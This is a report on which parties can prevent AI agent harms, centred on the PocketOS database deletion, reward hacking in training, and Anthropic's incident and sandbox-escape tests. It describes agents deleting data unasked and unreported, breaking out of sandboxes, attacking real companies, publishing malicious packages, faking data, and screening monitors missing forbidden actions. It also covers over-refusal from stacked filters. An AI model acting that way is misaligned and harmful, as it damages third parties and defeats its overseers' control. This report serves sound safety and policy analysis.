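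A pretrainer also has to decide who should go without dangerous knowledge. A vaccine laboratory needs some of the biology that a pretrainer would want to keep from the public. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calculates that with filtering, the computing required rises in proportion to the number of combinations of permitted subjects, because each combination needs its own training run. It proposes keeping each kind of knowledge in a separate part of one model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) takes a similar approach, directing dangerous knowledge into a reserved set of parameters that the developer sets to zero after training. In a test on Wikipedia articles, this removed biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering caused. If the approach works at commercial scale, one training run could serve both the laboratory and the public.

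None of this stops a model from using dangerous knowledge that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. An agent with a search tool can fetch such passages itself, although the team notes that a person with the same tool could find them without the model.

A post-training method called circuit breaking covers this gap. It scrambles the model's internal processing of a harmful topic, so the model fails even when the prompt contains the answer, but fine-tuning soon restores the ability. Filtering and circuit breaking look like a case of joint care, because an attacker who can choose between fine-tuning and supplying the text will get around either safeguard alone. Using both forces the attacker to combine fine-tuning with supplying the text, and that combination still defeated every model in the study.

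### Why filtering does little about a misjudged deletion

Filtering suits weapons biology because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with *propensities*, such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Another team's models, trained on text filtered for toxicity, did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues offer the distinction as a hypothesis, but it fits the PocketOS case well.

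The agent there needed no rare knowledge. Cloud companies publish instructions for deleting storage, and the agent could read them during the task. An agent that had never learned to delete anything couldn't do much of the work customers buy it for. The mistake was deleting that volume at that moment without asking, and a filter can't target that mistake by removing a small set of documents.

The choice of training text may still affect an agent's behavior somewhat. In preliminary experiments reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that discussed a model's tendency to cheat could make the model more or less likely to cheat, even though the documents contained no examples of cheating. For now, though, post-trainers have much more direct ways to change how an agent behaves.

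### How rewards teach an agent to persist, cheat or stop

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. They build tasks, each with an environment to act in and a way to score the result. The model attempts the tasks, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely, whether or not the developer intended those actions.

Suppose the score depends on software tests that the model can edit. Editing the tests may be the quickest way to a high score, and if the model does it once, training makes it more likely to do it again. Earning the reward without doing the task is called *reward hacking*. A broken task can teach excessive persistence in the same way. If the proper solution is unavailable but a forbidden one still scores, training rewards only the attempts that ignore the prohibition.

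In a September 2026 assessment of its models' conduct, Anthropic describes broken tasks of this kind in the training of Claude Mythos 5. On mock websites where the intended solution did not work, the model guessed passwords, reset other users' accounts and made up data. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that the environment was only a sandbox. The model excused reckless or dishonest acts in this way in about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes. The rate fell as training went on, so these tasks probably did not reward such conduct consistently.

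To teach an agent to stop, a developer has to reward it for stopping. Anthropic takes an ordinary task, makes it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the agent only when it accepts failure and leaves the obstacle alone. Anthropic calls these tasks alignment environments.

Training a model on tasks that allow cheating can lead to harmful behaviour well beyond those tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. In one simulation, based on a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face, it carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. The model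 had behaved far less badly before the extra training, which is fairly strong evidence that the cheating caused the change, at least in simulations.

Repairing a model after it has learned to cheat is unreliable. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an earlier Anthropic study of one such model. Standard training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming work. A post-trainer that tested only conversations would have concluded that the repair had worked.

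### What it costs to repair the rewards

In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software that ran them and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and faulty configuration. People had to judge each flag, and they sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, which left bad environments in use for longer.

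Anthropic does not report what any of this cost. Much of the burden was probably delay and skilled staff time, and much of it will recur, because each new model brings new environments to check. A post-trainer therefore has to repeat the work for each generation of models, but not for each customer.

### Anthropic's replication tests

After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic built simulations to measure how often its models would do such things. A second AI, the auditor, simulates the tested model's environment, including its websites, files and messages, and tries to draw out misconduct.

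The main scenario is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic made the exercise faulty, so that the model could solve it only by going outside the permitted targets. It counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

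In another set of scenarios, Anthropic gave the model ordinary software, data and operations tasks that it could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Anthropic counted how often the model tried to get out.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted escape in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
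| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The security exercise does not show steady progress. Mythos 5 was an outlier, and although Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better, they did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6. The results on escape attempts are more encouraging, and more relevant to most businesses, which do not ask their agents to hack anything.

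It is unclear how far these rates apply to real settings. The auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, so Anthropic thinks a fixed test would probably have produced lower rates. The company also does not know how often a deployed agent faces an impossible task with unclear permissions.

Another problem is that the tests were simulations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where their written reasoning correctly described the environment as simulated. A model that misbehaves only in simulations might do no harm in a real company. But in the real incident, Mythos 5 mistakenly described its surroundings as simulated too. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

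Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Anthropic had a partial remedy before it released Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model with some early alignment environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic also suspected that the environments made the model lazy. It released the version without them, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

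In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with more alignment environments. An AI grader scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in twelve simulated scenarios. The average was 5.2 for the midway copy, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the copy with the additional environments. Because both finished models were trained from the same midway copy, this is better evidence than a comparison across generations. But the scores measure reasoning, not how often the model did harm. Anthropic found no single root cause for the bias, so more of these environments may not remove it.

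### How much cheating differs between developers

Anthropic's tests cover only its own models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models from several developers on how often their agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

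Cheating here includes crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. This is close to what happened at PocketOS.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, the highest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors"). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, so models from the same developer can differ widely.

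These models differ in size, pretraining and post-training, and Gray Swan's rates do not separate the effects of each. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some evidence on the role of training from its cybersecurity tests, in which it counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi reported in July 2026 that five OpenAI and Anthropic models had attempted to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, including its alignment training, and not only on how capable the model is. AISI's percentages are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and models differ.

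### What a training fix is worth

A training fix has a fixed cost and applies to every copy of the model, whichever tools it uses. This is why post-training became worth paying for in the earlier example once the harms included leaks as well as deletions.

If each harmful run did the same damage, going from Mythos 5's 82 per cent to Mythos 5.1's 33 per cent would remove about 60 per cent of the expected harm in that scenario. Going from the worst rate in Gray Swan's test to the best would remove almost 99 per cent. That exceeds the 92.5 per cent at which training beat the tool provider's delay in the example. If $3 million could close that gap, a developer starting from a very high rate might be able to prevent harm more cheaply than any other single party. A developer already at 4.1 per cent would have much less harm left to prevent with the same spending.

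Even the best rate leaves substantial risk. If an agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of tempting situations, and the situations are independent, it has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them. At 4.1 per cent, the chance is above 98 per cent. Gray Swan designed its scenarios to make cheating possible, so 100 of them may correspond to a much larger number of everyday tasks, but a business that runs agents all day will eventually reach that number.

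Caution also takes up customers' time. In the example, training alone saves $7 million a year after its cost, or $700 per deployment. At $50 an hour, that is equivalent to 14 hours a year, or about 16 minutes a week. If the retrained agent wastes more time than that on unnecessary questions and abandoned tasks, the training makes the average customer worse off. Anthropic's choice of the more usable Mythos 5 shows that developers take this lost time seriously and can overestimate it.

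The benefit may not last if somebody trains the model further. Many businesses fine-tune models on their own documents without meaning to weaken any safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of the dangerous biology. Rathi and Radford also found that an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo the filtering of individual words as to undo a leading post-training method.

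Both studies tested safeguards against dangerous knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent's habit of stopping to ask. Still, a deployer that fine-tunes an agent would be unwise to assume that the habit survives. The deployer has become a post-trainer, usually without the original developer's tests.

Whether a fix reaches every copy of a model also depends on who holds the copies. If customers use the model through its developer's servers, the developer can replace it for all of them. If the developer has published the weights (the file of parameters that makes up the model), it can't recall copies already downloaded, and a corrected release helps only those who download it. This matters for agents because, as InternetUA reports, models with published weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. The pretrainer and the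 first post-trainer of such models have to take their precautions before release, whether or not they would bear any of the later losses.

### What trainers cannot know about later uses

A developer can train and test only for situations it has thought of. Anthropic had never given its models a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain.

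Some problems arise when a customer combines agents in a new way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, many of which could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A developer that tests its agents one at a time will therefore underestimate how often they cheat in teams, and the deployer decides whether they work in teams.

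The developer also cannot see what the agent has permission to do. In one of the real incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that incident, and it acted against the company's systems in about 69 per cent of reruns. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business only lowered the rate to 67 per cent. A banner prohibiting access cut it to 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading without changing anything. An explicit note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

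A post-trainer can teach a model to obey a note about which systems an agent may access, but it cannot write the note because it does not know what each customer allows. The operator knows this and can write the note in a sentence, but the note can prevent harmful actions only if the model has learned to obey it.

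## What model hosts and tool providers can prevent

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the plain-text security rules that developers write for coding agents. By its strict standard, only 4.4 per cent of the rules had a matching control built into the agent software. The rest depend on the model obeying them unless somebody enforces them elsewhere. The host can refuse to pass on a dangerous command, and the tool provider can refuse to carry it out or can make its effect reversible.

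### What a host can do with the traffic it sees

A host can check who its customers are, keep logs, screen requests and commands, suspend an account, or stop serving a model altogether. Identity checks help against people who intend harm, especially those who return under another name after a ban. They would not have helped at PocketOS, because it was a real company with an ordinary purpose. Logs don't prevent the first accident, but they let the host work out what happened and look for the same pattern among other customers. Keeping them means storing a great deal of customers' private work.

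Suspending an account stops harmless work as well as harmful work. In May 2026, Google suspended Railway's cloud account. According to daily.dev's (2026) summary of Railway's report, the suspension took down Railway's dashboard and interface, and later cut off customers whose programs ran on other companies' machines, because Railway's network depended on a component at Google. A model host that suspends a firm over one agent's mistake could likewise stop all the firm's other agents. Withdrawing a model is even less selective, because every customer loses it at once.

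Screening can be much more precise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that checks the agent's commands before they run. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. A fast filter screens anything riskier, and if it flags a command, the checking model reasons about it more carefully. The checking model receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the model toward approval.

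The check in Anthropic's own product blocks, among other things, an agent that starts searching configuration files for other tokens after a login error. This is close to what happened at PocketOS. Anthropic published its description of this behaviour in March 2026, a month before the PocketOS deletion, but PocketOS was using Cursor. A model host could run the same check on traffic from another firm's product, since the host sees the same messages and commands. The two firms would need to cooperate, because the product would have to handle refusals sensibly.

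### How often screening fails

The full check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

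Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the automated check with human approval. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful than people with their own code at stake, but Anthropic's real users also approve 97 per cent of prompts.

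The check does much worse on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test whose tasks placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The check missed 81 per cent of the forbidden actions. Some were types of action that skip the checking model by design, but the check also missed 70.3 per cent of the forbidden actions it is supposed to review.

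| Test of the automated check | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Simulated data theft | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

Dangerous actions are rare, so even a check with a low false-alarm rate can block many harmless actions for each dangerous one it stops. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, then out of a million actions the check would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 4,000 harmless ones, or 48 false alarms for each dangerous action stopped. The fast filter alone would stop 93 but raise about 910 false alarms for each. Whether the check is worth running depends on how much a false alarm costs. In Claude Code the agent usually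 tries another way, so if each retry cost ten cents, stopping one dangerous action would cost less than $5 in retries. If every false alarm ended a long task or called in an engineer, the same check might not be worth running.

The check uses a little extra computing for each command. Anthropic has not published the figure, but in August 2026 it stopped charging subscribers for the check. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

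### Hosting someone else's model

A developer that hosts its own model can screen its traffic, use the failures it finds to retrain the model, and replace the model for every customer. A cloud firm that serves open weights sees similar traffic but usually can't do much to fix the model. It could fine-tune the weights, but it lacks the developer's training environments and tests, and customers who chose a particular model expect to get that one. If the firm stops serving the model, customers can take the same weights to another host.

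Screening is therefore the cloud firm's main precaution, and the firm can use a screen built by others. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a screening model with published weights that any host could run. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed 9.5 per cent of harmful material on an English benchmark and wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless material. After corrections for mislabelled examples, the rates were 3.1 and 3.2 per cent. But the benchmark tests whether text is harmful, and a command to delete a volume is ordinary text, so a host can infer little from a low miss rate about how many mistaken deletions the model would catch.

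Adding more screens can also increase wrongful refusals. *CivicShield* (2026) estimates that a government chatbot with seven layers of protection would wrongly refuse 7.8 per cent of questions if each layer could refuse independently. It proposes that most layers instead add to a shared risk score, which it estimates would bring wrongful refusals below 3 per cent. Both figures come from a model based on assumed error rates, not from a test.

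In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior argues that leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that firms hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm. It is harder to decide how large a host's share should be if its customers cannot pay.

### When a gatekeeper should pay

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, analyse a platform that charges firms for access to users, some of whom the firms harm. They had companies such as Facebook and Amazon in mind, but a model host that sells access to deployers is in a similar position. The platform can reduce harm by raising its price or by *auditing* (spending money to find and block harmful firms).

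A host might have two kinds of customer (the figures are invented). A careful business gains $5,000 a year from its agent, before paying the host, and has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $200,000 accident. A careless business skips checks, so it gains $9,000 but has a 10 per cent chance of the same accident. Only the careful business's agent is worth running, because its expected harm of $4,000 is less than its gain, while the careless business's expected harm is $20,000.

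Whether a higher price gets rid of careless customers depends on how much they would have to pay after an accident. Hua and Spier write α for a firm's gain and θ for its probability of harm, with *b* for harmful firms and *g* for safe ones. Both kinds value access equally when the damages they pay are

*ŵ* = (α*_b_* − α*_g_*) / (θ*_b_* − θ*_g_*),

which is $4,000 / 0.08, or $50,000. If customers can pay much more than that, careless ones value access less, and the host can price them out. It will do so without being liable itself once customers can pay about $52,500, assuming that one customer in twenty is careless. If customers can pay less than $50,000, a higher price drives away the careful ones first. The host then has to find careless customers and block them, but without liability it has no reason to, because they pay the same fee as everyone else.

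Suppose customers can pay only $10,000. The obvious rule would make the host pay the other $190,000, but Hua and Spier show that this would lead it to audit too much. The host charges $4,800, the most a careful customer will pay, which leaves a careless customer with a profit of $3,200 after its own expected damages. Blocking that customer destroys the profit, and the host takes no account of this loss. With *d* for the harm and *w_s* for what the customer pays, the efficient payment by the host is

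*w_p*\* = *d* − *w_s* − (1 − θ*_g_*/θ*_b_*)(*ŵ* − *w_s*),

or $158,000. Victims go without the last $32,000. A 10 per cent chance of that loss is worth $3,200, which exactly offsets the profit that the host ignores.

Hua and Spier find that false alarms can justify making the host pay more rather than less. A host that sometimes blocks good customers loses their fees, which makes it more reluctant to screen, so it needs a stronger incentive.

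The case for liability is weaker if the people at risk can refuse to deal with the platform's customers. If they can see how carefully the platform audits, and they take all the harm into account, the platform gains business by being careful and liability can only make matters worse. If they can't see its efforts, liability is still useful. The people at the rental counters had no say in which host or cloud company PocketOS used, and gatekeeper liability does the most good in cases like theirs. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue more generally that economics no longer justifies a broad legal shield for platforms, partly because platforms can now monitor automatically.

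The analysis suits a cloud firm serving open weights to small businesses better than one serving a large bank, which can pay for its own accidents. It is also limited for agents because, in its main model, harm depends on the type of customer, which auditing can detect. Vetting customers would not stop a careful customer's agent from deleting the wrong volume. Checks on individual actions are therefore needed too, and the PocketOS case shows why the tool provider is often well placed to supply them.

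### The PocketOS deletion in full

Railway had received a warning eleven days earlier, on 13 April 2026, when a customer posted *Postgress volume lost* on its help forum (antjanlaban, 2026). The customer had meant to delete one of two storage volumes through Railway's programming interface but had deleted the other, which held the company's live data. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the interface was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. Railway did not change the interface at that point.

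On 23 April, according to Crane, Railway was promoting a service that connects AI agents to its platform. The next afternoon, Cursor's agent used the web-domain token to delete PocketOS's volume in nine seconds. Its request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and nothing in the request showed that the volume held live data. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

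Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that this should not have been possible. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Crane spent Saturday helping rental businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, and contacted a lawyer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full.

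So the data had still existed. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure. Much of the harm therefore came from the time it took to restore the data. A tested recovery procedure that took an hour would have spared most of the rental businesses the disruption that Saturday.

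Crane's post is the main source for what happened inside PocketOS. Crane wrote it in anger, before the recovery and while considering legal action, and the loss turned out to be less severe than the post described. Railway has confirmed what it could observe: the request, the account-wide token, the immediate deletion and the recovery. The forum reply to antjanlaban is even better evidence about the interface, because a Railway employee wrote it before the dispute.

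Other important facts depend on Crane's account, including the agent's task, its safety rules, the absence of any instruction to delete, and the damage to the rental businesses. Abdelwahab repeats that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but Railway's own records could hardly show this. A full session log from Cursor or the model's host could settle most of these points. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the accident.

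### Controls that work whichever model is calling

A tool provider can stop an action without knowing which model, if any, requested it. The most direct way is to limit what each credential permits. Crane and Abdelwahab were both partly right in their dispute over whether Railway offered narrow tokens. The company offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, so a token for the test environment could have protected the live one. But Abdelwahab lists no ordinary token that limits which actions an agent can take, such as one that can only change web domains. Only the separate system for connecting outside apps had permissions that detailed.

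Narrow credentials also have to be easy to choose. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services, offers a read-only template when a user connects an app, but selects the optional permissions by default. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, explains that anyone with a connection string for the Postgres service run by Prisma, a database company, can read and change the entire database, because Prisma cannot limit the string to certain tables or make it read-only.

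Confirmation steps are harder to design for agents than for people. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent could type the name itself, but a text message to the owner's phone would stop it, provided that it can't read the owner's messages.

Railway's built-in agent uses another kind of confirmation, preparing destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect. This may have prevented one loss in May 2026. A customer, danniel-porto (2026), believed in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that the agent had erased a live database, but Railway replied automatically that the changes had the status "Discarded" and had never taken effect. The protection may be incomplete, because another customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal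 By Integrated AI Agent* that the same agent had deleted a disk holding about 400 megabytes of backups of a live database. Railway did not publicly confirm or dispute this.

Delayed deletion accepts the command but leaves time to cancel it. Railway waits 48 hours. Palmer (2025), writing for the coding platform Replit, announced a seven-day period for deleted databases, and Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash folder at that computer-vision company. Keeping a deleted volume for 30 days uses a full month of storage, about 15 times as much as keeping it for 48 hours. A longer delay helps if nobody notices the deletion quickly. But users can empty Roboflow's trash immediately, so an agent with permission to do that could still permanently delete the data in two steps. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't help if an agent erases the records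 inside a volume without deleting the volume itself.

Spending limits reduce the damage from mistaken payments, as delays do for deletions. A payment service has to limit the total as well as each payment. With only a $500 limit per payment, an agent stuck in a loop can still spend $25,000 in 50 payments. A daily limit of $500 would cap the loss at $500 a day, but it would also stop a business from paying a legitimate $600 bill.

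Separate backups help even after the delay has run out. Railway's *Backups* explains that ordinary backups store only data that is not already in the volume or in other backups, so customers pay only for the difference. An independent copy costs more because it has to hold everything. Railway's documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began delaying the removal of backups too, which gives the customer two days to react but does not create a separate copy.

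### What each firm could have done, and at what cost

Any of the firms involved in the PocketOS loss could have made it less likely or less severe. None has published what its precautions would have cost, so the costs below are rough judgments.

| Firm | Possible precaution | Likely cost | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as trainer | More training to stop and ask | High, but shared by all customers | A lower chance of the deletion |
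| Anthropic, as host | Screening commands from Cursor | A little computing per command, plus false alarms | A good chance of blocking the search for tokens |
| Cursor | Holding destructive commands for approval | Interruptions for every user | Effective only if the user read the prompt |
| Railway | Applying its existing 48-hour delay to the interface | Low | Almost certain recovery within hours |
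| PocketOS | Removing the token and keeping a current copy elsewhere | Low for one firm, but each firm must repeat it | Very effective, if PocketOS had known of the risk |

In *Critical incident*, a support forum thread about another deletion, Cursor explained that one of its file protections covered its editing tools but not terminal commands. The PocketOS agent sent its request with a terminal command, so this gap may have mattered, but it is not clear which of Cursor's protections PocketOS had switched on.

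Railway's delay on volume deletion seems to have required the least new work because the company already had an automated process for it, which an earlier engineering article by Abdelwahab describes. Railway extended the delay to the interface within about a week of the accident and announced the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). It also promised to make clearer what each token can access.

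In the example with 10,000 deployments, a delay cost $500,000, which makes it cheaper than the deployers' precautions when there are more than 2,500 deployments. If extending an existing delay costs $50,000, it is cheaper when there are more than 250. Few tool providers with a serious business would have fewer than that.

Railway responded to one customer's loss on 13 April by explaining its rules, and changed the product only after a widely read post two weeks later. It had little financial reason to act after the first loss if it expected to pay nothing for it. Agents were also an expected kind of user. Railway now advertises setting up Cursor, Claude Code and other coding agents on its platform with one command.

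### What a tool provider cannot tell

A mistaken command can be identical to an intended one. When antjanlaban deleted the wrong volume, the request was valid, and the customer had permission and wanted to delete a volume. A tool provider could look for warning signs, such as a volume that a live service is still using, but a business shutting down a service would show the same signs. Delaying deletion protects the data without requiring the provider to judge anyone's intention.

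The cost of the delay falls on customers who never delete anything by mistake. Deleted volumes stayed visible during Railway's 48-hour wait, so a customer posting as meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, reported that deletion did not work and kept repeating the command. Railway has about 5.4 million workspaces, judging by its figures for a later security incident. If one in a hundred lost ten minutes a year to this sort of confusion, at $50 an hour, the total would be about $450,000 a year. That is nearly as much as the example's $500,000 budget for the delay, but far less than the $16 million of harm the delay prevented in that example.

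Confirmation by text message would be much more disruptive, because many customers delete things with scripts that run unattended. A provider could require it only for volumes that a customer has marked as live. That would avoid disrupting most users, but it would protect only customers who had marked their volumes correctly.

### When the tool provider is the victim

Tool providers hold credentials for many customers, which makes them attractive targets. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway that began on 20 October 2026. The intruder obtained and decrypted stored settings from up to 1.85 per cent of workspaces, or about 100,000. Such settings often contain passwords and keys for other services. Datta reports that Railway believed the attackers were after AI companies and asked those companies to cancel the exposed keys. Narrow credentials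 and spending limits at the other services would have reduced what a thief could do with each key stolen from Railway.

In other cases the agent itself is the intruder. In November 2026, a Railway engineer admitted running AI agents against Primcloud, a rival cloud company. *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* (Waqas, 2026) reports that, according to Primcloud's founder, the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned the company's network, though no data was lost. Axios describes a smaller case in Australia, where a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

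A company in this position already has a reason to protect itself because it bears part of the loss. It has less reason to consider its customers' losses, such as a lost place in a class. Making it pay for everything would also weaken the incentive for whoever sent the agent to prevent harm. And the company's cheapest precautions may not work against an agent that breaks in. Railway can give an invited agent a narrow token, but an agent that breaks in does not use the permissions it was given. Whoever controls the environment where that agent runs should keep it away from other companies' systems.

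## What sandbox builders can prevent

A sandbox is usually a virtual computer in a data centre, closed off so that an agent can reach only the files, networks and passwords the sandbox's builder allows. Unlike post-training and screening, a closed network connection does not rely on a model to judge a situation correctly. An agent in a well-sealed sandbox can therefore misjudge its task as badly as the one at PocketOS did without harming anyone outside.

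A sandbox holding only the project's files would have kept the PocketOS token out of the agent's reach. But a sandbox can't withhold a credential that the job requires, so isolation works best when a task needs little from the outside world. In 2026, tests of hacking ability led to several break-ins at real companies, even though such tests should suit isolation well because everything the agent is supposed to attack is fictional.

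### What isolation costs

The company Irregular builds security tests for AI developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. Checking the sandbox for an hour would take about two per cent of a 48-hour schedule, while a week of trying to break out of it would not fit even in 72 hours.

Isolation can also make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. A test without that access may understate what a model can do, and the developer may then release the model with too few safeguards.

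Developers have not published the financial cost of isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions only "significant cost and delays" from pausing and strengthening its research systems. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in April 2026, and most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. Assuming $25,000 per engineer per month, two months of this work would cost $7.5 million. Sandboxes were only part of the work, so this is a rough upper estimate of what Anthropic spent on staff time for sandboxes that spring.

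### Four incidents behind an open connection

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 and a fourth in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told the models they had no internet access, but that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left access open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

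The earliest, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the model accidentally cut off its own target machine, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's software blocked the command, and it tried seven more times. It also found the open connection and broke into an outside organisation's machine, where it collected passwords, changed settings and read one person's private information.

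Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the seven runs. In each, it attacked the real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also downloaded every user's email address and deleted a user's account. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious harm it had found.

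Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. The other 14 apparently leaked nothing useful, so the victims' own sandboxes seem to have contained most of the damage.

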